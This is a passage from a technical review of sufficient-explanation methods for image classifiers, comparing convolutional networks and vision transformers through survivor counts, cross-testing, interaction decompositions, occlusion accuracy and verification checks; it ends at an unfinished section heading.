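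The count covers only the explanations that beam search finds, and the search may not be equally thorough for every network. When any two explanations could share one patch, Shitole and colleagues found an average of 3.16 explanations per image with their restricted exhaustive search and 4.51 with a beam of width 15. Both searches used the same network and images, so the increase of more than 40% came entirely from the change in search method.

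With the wider beam, Shitole and colleagues found an average of 3.41 explanations for ResNet-50 and 4.51 for VGGNet. They suspect that the counts differ because the heatmaps that guide the search differ between networks. If they are right, some differences in the number of explanations reflect the quality of a heatmap.

Jiang and colleagues' supplement shows that a heatmap method can work much better on some networks than on others. They removed the highest-ranked parts of each image first and averaged the remaining confidence, so a low score means the heatmap ranked the important parts highly. On LeViT-256, the heatmap method Score-CAM scored 0.433, while iGOS++ scored 0.117. They conclude that Score-CAM may be less reliable on this network because it highlights some irrelevant areas. A search guided by a poor heatmap could miss small explanations and report larger ones, which have more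 subsets.

The published description of beam search also seems incomplete. Shitole and colleagues write that a search of width $w$ returns at most $w$ explanations, but their search of width 3 returns 4.18 on average. Jiang and colleagues use a width of 5 and report an average of 12.59 for LeViT-256. Both programs must collect the extra explanations somehow, perhaps by continuing to search after the first ones reach the threshold, and the number they find will depend on when they stop.

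The fixed grid is another source of error. A bird's head that fits inside one patch counts as one piece of evidence, but if the same head lies where four patches meet, showing all of it takes four. The four-patch explanation has more subsets, and hiding one patch removes only a quarter of the head, so more of those subsets may survive. This effect may average out over thousands of photographs, but it adds noise to the count for any single image. Shifting the grid by half a patch and repeating the count would show how much the grid's position matters.

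Chockler and colleagues point out that a rigid grid can also miss explanations. Based on results from their own tool, which doesn't use a grid, they describe ResNet50 as similar to ConvNeXt and both as very different from a vision transformer, whereas Jiang and colleagues' survivor counts put ConvNeXt-T with the transformers. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Chockler and colleagues counted separate explanations instead of surviving subsets, and they used a large ConvNeXt and a transformer with a different patch size.

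Exhaustively searching small masks on a few hundred photographs would show whether beam search misses more small explanations in some networks than in others. A 7 by 7 grid has 231,525 masks of one to four patches, so a classifier that processes 1,000 images a second could test them all in about four minutes per photograph.

### Better statistics

The most useful replacement for the total count would be the share of subsets that survive at each size. For seven-patch explanations, for example, this is the percentage of distinct subsets that keep half of the confidence with one patch removed, then two, then three. Comparing networks only on explanations of equal size, and on the same photographs where possible, would prevent differences in explanation size from distorting the comparison. Counting each subset once would remove the repetition. If layer-normalised ConvNeXt-T still kept a much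 larger share than the batch-normalised version, the finding about normalisation would no longer depend on explanation size or repeated counting.

Even the count after one deletion would be informative. Each set within an explanation can be reached in only one way at that point, so it can't be counted more than once. For Swin-T, this would take about 71 runs of the classifier per image once the explanations are known, far fewer than the full count.

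Medians would show whether the averages describe typical photographs. If Swin-T's median number of surviving sub-explanations per image is also many times ResNet50's, a few enormous explanations can't account for the difference. The share of all survivors that comes from the top 1% of images would also be useful. Both figures can be calculated from the counts for each image, which Jiang and colleagues must already have produced to get their averages.

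Calibrating the networks to match would test whether the gap comes from the scale of their probabilities. The simplest way is to fit a temperature for each network on full images, then repeat both the search and the count. The search has to be repeated because a different scale changes which sets are explanations, as in the four-patch example.

Good calibration on full images doesn't guarantee good calibration on masked ones, though. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) leave the network unchanged but adjust its output scores so that predictions on masked images agree better with those on the full images. They recommend a separate adjustment for each fraction of the image hidden. On a set of brain scans, their method improved the explanations from LIME and SHAP.

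Sridhar and colleagues' method would need some changes before it could support a survivor count. With 1,000 classes, the full adjustment has about a million parameters and could easily overfit; they suggest a simpler version for such cases. They also fitted it on randomly chosen patches, whereas beam search selects patches that give high confidence. An adjustment that treats classes differently can also change the ranking of masks as well as the scale of their scores.

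Another option avoids fitting anything. Let $L(N)$ be the log-odds of the predicted class with the patches in $N$ visible, $L(x)$ the log-odds on the full image and $L(\varnothing)$ the log-odds on the baseline image. The share of the evidence that remains is then

$$\frac{L(N)-L(\varnothing)}{L(x)-L(\varnothing)}.$$

Doubling every log-odds value leaves this share unchanged. In the four-patch example, if the log-odds with nothing visible are −3 in the first network and −6 in the second, three patches keep 75% of the evidence in both. A weakness of the measure is that a fall in confidence from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers the log-odds considerably but hardly matters for the prediction. The measure would work best alongside the likelihood ratio.

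The most important missing experiment is probably to repeat the count for the layer-normalised and batch-normalised versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with a constant grey baseline instead of blur. This should take less computing than the original count if these versions also have far fewer survivors with grey than with blur. If batch normalisation still removes most of the survivors, the effect is not specific to blurred images. If the gap between the two versions largely disappears, normalisation mainly changes how these networks respond to blur.

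## Do other measurements agree with the counts?

The survivor counts separate ConvNeXt and the non-distilled transformers from the other networks. Researchers who compared networks without counting sub-explanations agree that networks of different designs rely on different parts of an image, but they don't find the same two groups. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because a network can need very few pixels to recognise a goldfinch and still build up its confidence from many.

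### The smallest set of pixels that keeps the label

In 2025, Kelly and colleagues used ReX to find one minimal sufficient set of pixels for each of 15 networks on each of 1,000 ImageNet images. Each set had to keep the network's top label when all other pixels were set to zero. The networks came from five families, three from each. The families included ConvNeXt-V2, an updated ConvNeXt; EVA, a vision transformer designed to scale to over a billion parameters; and Inception, an older convolutional design that uses filters of several sizes in each layer.

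| Family | Average share of the image in the set |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5–8% |
| EVA | 5–7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 10–16% |
| ResNet152 | 13–14% |
| Inception | 23–25% |

The small sets for ConvNeXt fit the earlier finding that ConvNeXt-T's explanations were smaller than ResNet50's. But there is no clear boundary between transformers and ResNets. One ViT needs 9.9% of the image and another needs 15.6%, and all three ResNet152s fall between them. EVA, also a transformer, needs less than any of the ResNets. It is much larger than the transformers Jiang and colleagues tested and was trained on more data, so its small sets may come from scale and training rather than architecture.

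Kelly and colleagues suspect that very small sets are a sign of overfitting, and call the large networks "myopic". They also say that the size of a set seems to indicate how well a network handles unnatural images, such as a photograph that is 95% blank, which would make a small set a strength. We can't tell from the measurement which interpretation is right.

It can't separate compositional from disjunctive use either, because Kelly and colleagues didn't remove parts of the sets to see how the confidence fell.

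The study also measured how much the sets of different networks overlap, using the Dice coefficient. For two sets of pixels $P$ and $Q$, this is

$$\frac{2\,|P \cap Q|}{|P| + |Q|},$$

which is 0 if they share no pixels and 1 if they are identical. Between the best networks of the five families, the averages ranged from 0.14 (EVA and Inception) to 0.30 (ConvNeXt and ViT).

Some of these scores are low because the sets differ in size. EVA Giant's sets cover about 5% of the image and Inception's about 22%. Sets of these sizes would score only about 0.37 even if the smaller one always lay inside the larger, and about 0.08 if they were placed at random. Size matters much less for ConvNeXt and ViT. Their sets cover roughly 6% and 10% of the image, so their score could have reached 0.75.

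Kelly and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so their scores don't show how much two runs on the same network overlap. The nearest comparison comes from a different method, SEAMS. When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated it on one network, the masks overlapped on about 60% of their combined area, which corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 0.75.

Little overlap between two networks' sets doesn't prove that the networks need different evidence, because ReX returned only the highest-ranked set for each image. On a photograph of a seashell, most of the networks' sets clustered around the upper part of the shell, but ResNet152's was in a completely different place. Both regions might be sufficient for all of the networks, and ResNet152 might just rank them differently. Networks with very similar sets can also give different labels, as when ConvNeXt labelled a photograph "television" and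 EVA labelled it "home theater".

Wrong predictions had slightly larger sets, by 2.6% of the image after allowing for differences between networks. Kelly and colleagues suggest that an unusually large set could serve as a warning of a possible mistake. The effect is statistically clear but small compared with the differences between networks, so any such check would need a separate threshold for each network.

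### ConvNeXt with ResNet50, or with the transformers?

ConvNeXt is similar to the transformers in its survivor counts, but Chockler and colleagues consider it closer to ResNet50. The table gives the share of ImageNet images with at least two non-overlapping sufficient masks, calculated from the counts they published.

| Network | MultEX, top label only | MultEX, label and 90% of confidence | Beam search, 90% of confidence |
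|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% | 30% |
| ConvNeXt (large) | 98% | 13% | 28% |
| ViT (32-pixel squares) | 31% | 5% | 10% |

In every column, the transformer has the fewest images with several masks. ConvNeXt is close to ResNet50 in two columns but closer to the transformer in the middle one.

Jiang and colleagues also found that ConvNeXt-T has a similar number of explanations to the newer ResNet50s. ConvNeXt-T resembles the transformers only in its survivors, which MultEX doesn't count.

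The results for the original ResNet50 are harder to reconcile. In Jiang and colleagues' study it had fewer explanations than the small vision transformer DeiT-S, but in the table it is far ahead. One reason may be that the two groups used different versions of ResNet50. Chockler and colleagues used the default weights from TorchVision, a standard software library. In recent releases, those weights come from a newer training recipe, so their network is probably closer to the newer ResNet50s in Jiang and colleagues' study. Another possible reason is that Jiang and colleagues allowed explanations to overlap, which favours networks with many variations on one region.

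The baseline image could contribute too. MultEX fills the hidden area with a constant value, and this kind of fill also makes ConvNeXt-T's survivor counts more like ResNet50's.

One comparison in MultEX's results supports the survivor counts. On ResNet50, about half of the images with several masks that keep the label still have several when each mask must also keep 90% of the confidence. The share is only about one in eight on ConvNeXt and about one in six on the transformer. Chockler and colleagues say that ConvNeXt doesn't need many pixels to classify an image but does need many to be confident. This is close to what Jiang and colleagues mean by "compositional". However, the comparison uses only one network per family, and ConvNeXt's tendency to give moderate probabilities could produce the same pattern.

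### Testing one network on another's regions

Jiang and colleagues' second method, cross-testing, checks whether regions that matter to one network are also useful to another. It works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap of the image for one network with iGOS++, at a resolution of 28 by 28.
2. Start from a fully blurred image and reveal the original pixels in the order of the heatmap, most important first.
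3. Run another network at each stage and average its confidence in the class (its insertion score, $s$).
4. Rescale the result as $(s-b)/(t-b)$, where $t$ is that network's average confidence on full images and $b$ its average on fully blurred ones.

A result of 0 means the revealed pixels were no more useful than blur, and 1 means the network was on average as confident as it was on full images. These are the results for four of the networks.

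| Heatmap from | Scored on VGG19 | Scored on ConvNeXt-T | Scored on Swin-T | Scored on distilled DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Swin-T | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Distilled DeiT-S | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Each network does best with its own heatmap, but scores with another network's are often around 0.8, so networks can make considerable use of regions chosen for a different one. This is compatible with the small overlaps that Kelly and colleagues found, because a network may do well with another's regions and still do better with its own. But the scores are averaged over every stage, including those at which most of the picture is visible, which makes networks look more alike than they would on a small mask.

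Jiang and colleagues used the full table of 19 networks to draw a map in which networks with similar scores lie close together. The map has five rough clusters: older convolutional networks, newer convolutional networks, ConvNeXts, non-distilled transformers and distilled transformers. Learning from a convolutional teacher moves a transformer towards the convolutional networks. For example, DeiT-S's heatmaps score 0.70 on VGG19, and those of its distilled version score 0.79.

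The differences between clusters can be compared with the differences between copies of the same model. Jiang and colleagues trained Swin-T several times with different random seeds and tested the copies on each other's heatmaps, and the average score was 0.87. Swin-T's heatmaps scored almost as high, 0.85, on DeiT-S, a different transformer. They scored only 0.72 on VGG19, a drop too large to be explained by differences between training runs.

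#### Do older networks use fewer features?

VGG19's heatmaps work well on ConvNeXt-T (0.82), but ConvNeXt-T's work poorly on VGG19 (0.65). Jiang and colleagues find the same imbalance between older convolutional networks and newer networks in general. They conclude that the older ones use fewer features, which are probably a subset of those the newer ones use.

Another possible explanation for the result is that newer networks are better at recognising incomplete pictures, whichever parts are visible. VGG19 reaches 0.94 with its own heatmap, so blur alone doesn't prevent it from recognising images, but it may still depend on seeing exactly the right parts.

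The quality of the heatmaps matters as well. When Jiang and colleagues filled the hidden area with zeros, VGG19's heatmaps scored 0.71 on ConvNeXt-T, slightly above the 0.68 for ConvNeXt-T's own, so ConvNeXt-T's heatmaps can't be a very good account of what it needs. ConvNeXt-T's heatmaps scored only 0.32 on VGG19. With blur, both networks scored about 0.95 on their own heatmaps, so the imbalance in the table is more trustworthy than the one with zeros.

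#### The same regions, used differently

Cross-testing and survivor counts can disagree. Batch normalisation removed most of the survivors from the small-filter version of ConvNeXt-T, but the network's heatmaps scored almost the same on ResNet50 before and after the change (0.72 and 0.74), and it stayed with the other ConvNeXts on the map. The matching change in Swin-T affected the score somewhat more (0.77 and 0.82). The type of normalisation therefore seems to affect how a network combines its evidence more than where it finds it, at least in ConvNeXt.

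The batch-normalised networks also had the most surprising scores, with ConvNeXt-T reaching 1.24 and Swin-T 1.11 on their own heatmaps. This means that, on average, they were more confident on partly blurred images than on fully visible ones. These scores count against the suspicion that batch normalisation produces few survivors merely because its stored averages lower a network's confidence on blurred images. They don't rule it out, because the score is weak evidence about images with only three or four visible patches.

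Jiang and colleagues also averaged the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and one of the newer ResNet50s. The combination classified 82.9% of images correctly, compared with 82.1% for ConvNeXt-T, the best of the three. They see this as a sign that combining networks that use different features helps. The 0.8-point gain is weak evidence for that, because averaging several networks of the same design often helps too, and they don't report the accuracy of three ConvNeXt-Ts combined.

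### Writing the output as ANDs and ORs

A separate line of research tries to describe a network's behaviour directly in logical terms. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) express the network's output on every masked version of an image as a sum of "interactions". An AND interaction adds its effect only when all the patches in a set $S$ are visible, while an OR interaction does so when at least one of them is.

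Let $N$ be the set of all patches and $v(T)$ the log-odds of the class when only the patches in $T$ are visible. The method splits this value into two parts, $v(T) = u^{\text{AND}}(T) + u^{\text{OR}}(T)$, and calculates the effects as

$$I^{\text{AND}}_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, u^{\text{AND}}(T),$$

$$I^{\text{OR}}_S = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, u^{\text{OR}}(N \setminus T).$$

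Here $|S|$ is the number of patches in $S$, and $N \setminus T$ means all the patches except those in $T$.

Suppose an image has two patches, A and B, and either can replace the other. Set the log-odds to 0 with nothing visible and to 1 with A, B or both visible. If we assign everything to the AND part, then $I^{\text{AND}}_A = I^{\text{AND}}_B = 1 - 0 = 1$, and

$$I^{\text{AND}}_{AB} = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1.$$

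The negative effect stops the classifier from counting the same evidence twice. If we assign everything to the OR part instead, then $I^{\text{OR}}_A = I^{\text{OR}}_B = 1 - 1 = 0$, and

$$I^{\text{OR}}_{AB} = -(1 - 1 - 1 + 0) = 1.$$

The table adds two other cases, one in which the classifier needs both patches and one in which each patch adds half.

| Effects of A, of B, and of A with B | Both needed | Each adds half | Either will do |
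|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the AND part | 0, 0, +1 | +0.5, +0.5, 0 | +1, +1, −1 |
| Everything in the OR part | +1, +1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, 0 | 0, 0, +1 |

Both rows reproduce the classifier's output exactly, whichever patches are visible. We therefore can't determine from the outputs alone whether "either will do" is one OR or three ANDs. We can choose any split between ANDs and ORs, and the choice can differ for every mask.

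Researchers make this choice by looking for the shortest description. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) adjusts the split to minimize the sum of the absolute effects. When either patch is enough, the sum is 3 with only ANDs, 2 with an even split and 1 with only the OR, so the method selects the OR. When the classifier needs both patches, it selects the AND. These are the answers we want, but they depend on preferring short descriptions.

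*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) treats an OR as a special kind of AND. This makes sense because "at least one is visible" is the opposite of "all are hidden". Some of its counts include only ANDs, so the number of interactions in them is weak evidence of how often a network uses alternatives.

#### Alternatives that look like noise

An OR interaction joins single patches, but real alternatives usually consist of several patches each. In the earlier example with two goldfinches, one classifier needed either patches 1 and 2 or patches 3 and 4. If its log-odds are 1 when either bird is complete and 0 otherwise, we can describe it with three ANDs: +1 for patches 1 and 2, +1 for patches 3 and 4, and −1 for all four. No other split has a smaller sum of absolute effects.

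A purely disjunctive classifier can therefore have no OR interactions in its shortest description. Its use of alternatives appears as a negative interaction among many patches. This is a problem because this research tends to treat large interactions that cancel each other out as noise. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* that such interactions emerge mainly when a network starts to overfit, and only on some images. Many of them may well be noise, but interactions produced by a classifier's real use of alternatives would look similar.

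#### What the image studies report

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) report the largest recent study in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They tested four image networks, VGG-16 and three ResNets, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They chose ten regions per photograph, which gives 1,024 possible masks and about 2,000 possible interactions. Only 10 to 79 interactions had a noticeable effect on average, depending on the network (the range includes language models and a network for 3D shapes). The 100 strongest interactions reproduced the outputs on all masks almost perfectly.

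Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, removed parts of vision transformers as well as ResNets. They found that each network's performance suffered badly only when interactions among one to three patches began to disappear.

These results don't settle whether transformers are more compositional than convolutional networks. The studies combine AND and OR effects when they report the strength of interactions of each size, so they don't show which kind dominates. Zhang, Ren and Lou also hid only the ten most active of 25 regions and left the other 15 visible throughout. Alternative evidence in one of those 15 could support the prediction on every mask and make the ten regions seem less important than they are. They also hid regions in an early layer of the network instead of in the photograph.

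According to Li and colleagues, interactions are sensitive to the free choice of split, which makes comparisons between networks unstable. They fit two networks together, with a penalty that is lower when both have the same interactions. This gives steadier results but also favours agreement. Small errors also cause difficulty, because the effect of ten patches together is a sum of 1,024 outputs with alternating signs. The method therefore allows for a little noise in each output.

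A useful next step would be to compare the layer-normalised and batch-normalised ConvNeXts in this way, using the same regions and the same rule for the split. If batch normalisation makes a network less compositional, more of its effect should come from interactions among several patches and less from single patches.

### Accuracy with random parts missing

The simplest measurement is to hide randomly chosen parts of many images and record how often the network still gives the right label. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer and colleagues, 2021) made this a popular way to compare transformers with convolutional networks. Jiang and colleagues report that removing half of the image regions left DeiT-S with 70% accuracy and ResNet50 with 0.1%, the accuracy of guessing among 1,000 classes.

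The direction agrees with the survivor counts, since DeiT-S has eight times as many survivors as ResNet50. Random hiding especially disrupts a network that needs a complete set of patches. A random half of a 7 by 7 grid contains all of a particular seven-patch set about once in 250 tries, compared with almost one in four for a two-patch set. Missing evidence probably isn't the only reason for such a complete failure, since removing many separate regions can also create false borders all over the picture.

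The four imaginary classifiers from the goldfinch example show what accuracy can and cannot distinguish. There are six ways to hide two of the four patches.

| Classifier | Patches in a minimal sufficient explanation | Correct label with two patches hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A: adds up patches | 4 | 6 of 6 |
| B: needs one complete bird | 2 | 2 of 6 |
| C: needs every patch | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| D: prefers one complete bird, accepts half | 2 | 6 of 6 |

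Accuracy and explanation size together distinguish A, B, C and D, although accuracy alone can't distinguish A from D, and size alone can't distinguish A from C or B from D. Both take less computation to measure than survivors, so it would be worth measuring them on the same networks with the same baseline image. The combination would be less decisive for real networks, because a network can keep the same label with very low confidence.

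More recent experiments show that training can matter as much as the type of network. *TdAttenMix* (2025) tested DeiT-S with patches removed at random, from the main object only, or from the background only, and found that a new way of mixing training images improved the network's accuracy at every level of occlusion. *Growing to See* (2026) compared ways of enlarging a vision transformer during training. With half of the image hidden, one of them preserved about 75% of the network's original accuracy, compared with about 52% for ordinary training. In one set of tests, the method with the best accuracy on complete images was not the most robust. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* found that the gaps between networks widen as more of the vehicle is covered, and concluded that training on covered objects can help more than general augmentation.

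*CODI* (2026) runs three separate tests on transformers, hiding patches at random, hiding the patches a transformer attends to most, and shuffling the patches. Its new training method improved the results on all three, and under random hiding the improvement was largest when little of the image remained. *CODI* attributes this to evidence spread over more of the picture. That is plausible, but a network that can rely on any one of several small sets of patches could do equally well. The shuffling test checks whether the arrangement of the parts matters, which survivor counts don't measure.

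### Do the effects of separate regions add up?

Another test hides two regions at once and compares the effect with the sum of the effects of hiding each one alone. For the three two-patch classifiers above, the log-odds fall as follows.

| | Both needed | Each adds half | Either will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hide B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum of the separate effects | 2 | 1 | 0 |
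| Hide A and B together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Regions A and B work like an AND if the sum of their separate effects is larger than their joint effect, and they can replace each other if the sum is smaller. When everything is assigned to the AND part, the difference between the sum and the joint effect is exactly the AND interaction between A and B, so the test can be run without deciding how to split the effects between AND and OR.

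This measurement has the same weakness as hiding single patches, because the rest of the image stays visible. If the two regions are halves of one goldfinch and a second bird in the image is enough for the prediction, hiding either half or both has no effect. The effects then add up (0 + 0 = 0) even though the classifier is disjunctive.

Brendel and Bethge used a test of this kind in a 2019 paper on networks that classify an image from small local features, regardless of their arrangement. They hid several separate regions of ImageNet photographs and compared the joint effect on the network's score with the sum of the individual effects. In VGG-16, the joint effect was close to the sum when the regions were far enough apart, but the match was weaker in deeper and more accurate networks.

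This can be consistent with the survivor counts, in which the closely related VGG19 is one of the less compositional networks, because a network can add up its evidence perfectly and still have few survivors. Suppose its log-odds start at 2.2 and fall by 2 with each patch removed. Its confidence then falls from 0.90 to 0.55 after one patch and to 0.14 after two. Whether VGG19 behaves like this is unknown, but it would be easy to check by recording the log-odds as well as the confidence while removing patches from its explanations.

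## How can a sufficient explanation be verified?

The comparisons between networks are hard to reconcile, partly because each measures something slightly different. But anyone who can run the classifier can check a single sufficient explanation, whichever method found it. The table lists the main checks for an explanation of seven patches, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Work | What a pass establishes |
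|---|---|---|
| Show only the seven patches | 1 run | They are enough with this baseline image |
| Hide each of the seven in turn | 7 runs | No single patch can go |
| Test every smaller selection from them | 127 runs | The explanation is minimal with this baseline image |
| Show them against many other backgrounds | 59 runs or more | They are probably enough for most backgrounds of that kind |
| Prove the result for every permitted filling | 1 query to a proving program | They are enough for all of those fillings |

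### Running the classifier again

The basic check is to run the classifier on the masked image and see whether its confidence is at least 90% of its confidence on the full image. The classifier must also be run on the completely masked image, which has to fail the same test.

The verification run has to use the exact mask claimed to be sufficient. A soft mask from a gradient method, or a heatmap enlarged for display, shows slightly different pixels from a definite set of patches, which can change the result near the threshold.

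A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same input, so a passed test has no statistical uncertainty. However, it proves sufficiency only for the classifier, photograph and baseline image tested. For example, a set of pixels that passes when the rest of the photograph is blurred can fail when the rest is replaced with black.

### Can anything be left out?

Hiding each patch of the explanation in turn shows whether any single patch is unnecessary. If none is, the explanation is fully minimal for a monotone classifier, but it may not be for other classifiers, as the earlier example with patches A, B and C showed. Xing and Lagniez (2026) use the term "one-step minimality" for the weaker result that no single patch can be removed, in their paper on *MiSS*, a method for explaining classifiers of 3D scans.

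The only general way to prove full minimality by running the classifier is to test every proper subset of the explanation. At 1,000 images a second, this takes about a minute for an explanation of 16 patches and 17 minutes for one of 20.

No fast method is likely to check minimality for every classifier. Chockler and colleagues proved that checking minimality with a fixed baseline is co-NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in co-NP. Their proof turns a logical puzzle into a classifier. Suppose the puzzle has one yes-or-no variable per pixel, and setting every variable to "yes" doesn't solve it. The classifier accepts the fully visible image, and it accepts a partly visible one exactly when setting the visible pixels to "yes" and the hidden ones to "no" solves the puzzle. The full image is a minimal explanation only if the puzzle has no solution, and no known method can establish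 that quickly for every puzzle.

One smaller sufficient subset is enough to show that an explanation isn't minimal, so trying a few thousand random subsets is worthwhile even when an explanation is too large to test completely. If none of them is sufficient, the explanation may still not be minimal.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Many papers evaluate explanations with insertion and deletion scores instead. The insertion score, also used in cross-testing, is the classifier's average confidence as the original pixels are added to a baseline image, most important first. The deletion score is its average confidence as pixels are removed from the full image in the same order. A good ranking should give a high insertion score, because confidence rises early, and a low deletion score, because confidence falls early.

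Jiang and colleagues calculate the average as the area under the confidence curve. If $f_t$ is the confidence after $t$ of $T$ steps, the score is

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(f_t+f_{t+1}\right).$$

In this invented example, two methods have ranked the pixels of the same photograph, and each step reveals another fifth of the image.

| Share of image revealed | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 |
|---|---|---|
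| 0% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For ranking 1, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.325, 0.70, 0.85, 0.925 and 0.95. They add up to 3.75, and dividing by 5 gives an insertion score of 0.75. Ranking 2 also scores 0.75.

Yet the two rankings give sufficient explanations of very different sizes. Ranking 2 passes the threshold of 0.855 (90% of 0.95) with a fifth of the image, while ranking 1 passes it with three fifths. The score measures the order of the pixels by averaging over all the stages, so it can't show whether a particular set passes, and it doesn't test whether a passing set contains anything unnecessary.

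A method with a higher insertion score can still produce larger sufficient sets. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, Chockler and colleagues found that LIME had a higher insertion score than their own tool, ReX (0.73 against 0.69, after dividing by the confidence on the full image). But when they used each tool's ranking to extract a set of pixels that kept the top label, the set covered an average of 22% of the image for LIME and 17% for ReX.

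Deletion scores have a worse problem, because they penalise a ranking for finding alternatives. In the example with two goldfinches, patches 1 and 2 showed the upper bird, and patches 3 and 4 showed the lower one. Classifier B gave 0.95 if either bird was complete and 0.10 otherwise.

| Order of patches | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (one bird, then the other) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
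| 1, 3, 2, 4 (half of each bird first) | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The first order has the better insertion score because it reveals a complete bird as early as possible, and the second has the better deletion score because it damages both birds as early as possible. Any other order gives one of these two results, so no order can be best on both scores.

Chockler and colleagues conclude that the deletion score is a poor measure of an explanation's quality, and illustrate this with two photographs. One shows a starfish, for which ReX found four separate sufficient regions. Its insertion score was excellent, at 0.97, but its deletion score was 0.32, because the classifier's confidence stayed high until most of those regions were removed. The other shows a bison and has only one important region. Its deletion score was better, at 0.10.

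They have an interest in this conclusion because ReX does badly on deletion, but their other figures support it. On ResNet50 and ImageNet, GradientSHAP, a gradient-based heatmap method, had the best deletion score of nine tools (0.10, against 0.34 for ReX). A set of pixels chosen by GradientSHAP's ranking had to cover 29% of the image to keep the label, compared with 3% for ReX's ranking.

### Is there another explanation in the rest of the image?

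We can test whether a sufficient explanation has alternatives by running the classifier once more with the explanation hidden and the rest of the image visible. If the prediction stays the same, the rest of the image is also sufficient, so it must contain at least one other minimal explanation that shares no patches with the first. This argument doesn't require a monotone classifier.

If the prediction fails without the explanation's patches, the explanation is also necessary. Kelly and Chockler call a set "complete" if it is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller set inside it is both. For Classifier B, the upper bird is sufficient but not complete, because the lower bird can replace it. A complete set needs three patches, such as the whole upper bird and half of the lower one.

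Kelly and Chockler's program uses ReX's ranking of the pixels to add one pixel at a time to a blank image, hiding the same pixel in the photograph. It stops when the classifier gives the partly filled image the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the masked photograph. A further stage adds "adjustment pixels" until the confidence matches that on the full photograph to four decimal places. Kelly and Chockler call the result 1-complete.

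The experiments covered ResNet50, MobileNet (a small convolutional network) and Swin-T on about 4,000 ImageNet images and two other collections. Sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image on average, and 1-complete sets about 53%. The program took about 6 seconds per image for the two convolutional networks and 16 seconds for Swin-T.

The 53% doesn't mean that the networks need half of the picture as evidence, because some of those pixels are included only to lower the confidence. When a complete set gives more confidence than the full photograph, the program adds the least important pixels until the confidence falls to its original level. In the washbasin photograph, it had to show 82% of the image to reach that level. Sets of this size mostly show how hard it is to reproduce an exact confidence value.

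The labels that appear after hiding a complete set are more informative. ResNet50's label changed from "ladybug" to "leaf beetle" in one case and from "washbasin" to "toilet seat" in another. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, hiding the complete set, which included the muzzle, changed the label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The hidden pixels had distinguished one kind of monkey from another, while the rest of the photograph was still enough to produce a monkey label.

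Kelly and Chockler also ran the program with rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM. The 1-complete sets were similar in size, at 54% and 59% of the image. The sufficient sets varied far more in size. With Grad-CAM, they had about 2,600 pixels on ResNet50 but 30,500 on Swin-T, more than half of the image. A large sufficient set can therefore result from the ranking, so it doesn't by itself show that the network needs a lot of evidence.

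### Trying other backgrounds

A stronger test of sufficiency varies the filling around the visible patches. The simplest version repeats the first check with blur, black, grey and perhaps noise. An explanation that passes with every filling is less likely to depend on a peculiarity specific to one of them.

Published comparisons rarely test whether an individual explanation found with one fill for the hidden pixels also passes with another. When Jiang and colleagues compared blur with grey, they reran the whole search, so their results don't show how many of the explanations found with blur would also pass with grey. Kelly and Chockler define explanations that must hold in several "contexts", which can include a different photograph as the background, but in their experiments they set every hidden pixel to zero.

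The background can also come from the photograph itself, as in the ladybug example, where a few more pixels changed ResNet50's label to "eft". An explanation of seven patches leaves 42 others, which can be revealed in about 4.4 trillion combinations. Kelly and Chockler's program is meant to find explanations that hold for all partial maskings, but it tests only two pictures at each step, so it could easily miss a failure like the one with the ladybug.

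Random sampling is a reasonable compromise. If an explanation keeps the label on all of 59 randomly chosen backgrounds, we can be 95% confident that it would do so on at least 95% of backgrounds of the same kind. This is because an explanation that worked on only 95% of them would pass 59 times in a row with probability $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The same confidence for 99% of backgrounds requires 299 passes in a row.

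Xing and Lagniez build such a test into their search. They divide a 3D scan into regions and replace the hidden regions with pieces from a bank of realistic shapes. The program keeps sampling until the samples show with enough confidence that the share of successes is above or below a chosen level. If it reaches the limit on samples first, it uses the share observed so far, which is weaker evidence.

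The guarantee applies only to the kind of background that the program sampled. Choosing a background is awkward for photographs, because blank backgrounds look unnatural and pieces of other photographs may contain another object that the classifier recognizes. If a tennis ball appears next to a Pomeranian's face and the label changes to "tennis ball", the face may still be good evidence for a dog.

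Sampling can also miss rare failures. Bassan and colleagues give an example in their 2026 work on additive networks, which process each input separately and add up the results. Someone who samples one input's effect at a few values may see only positive effects and conclude that another input determines the prediction. But the effect may drop far enough between those values to reverse the prediction.

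### Proving it for every permitted filling

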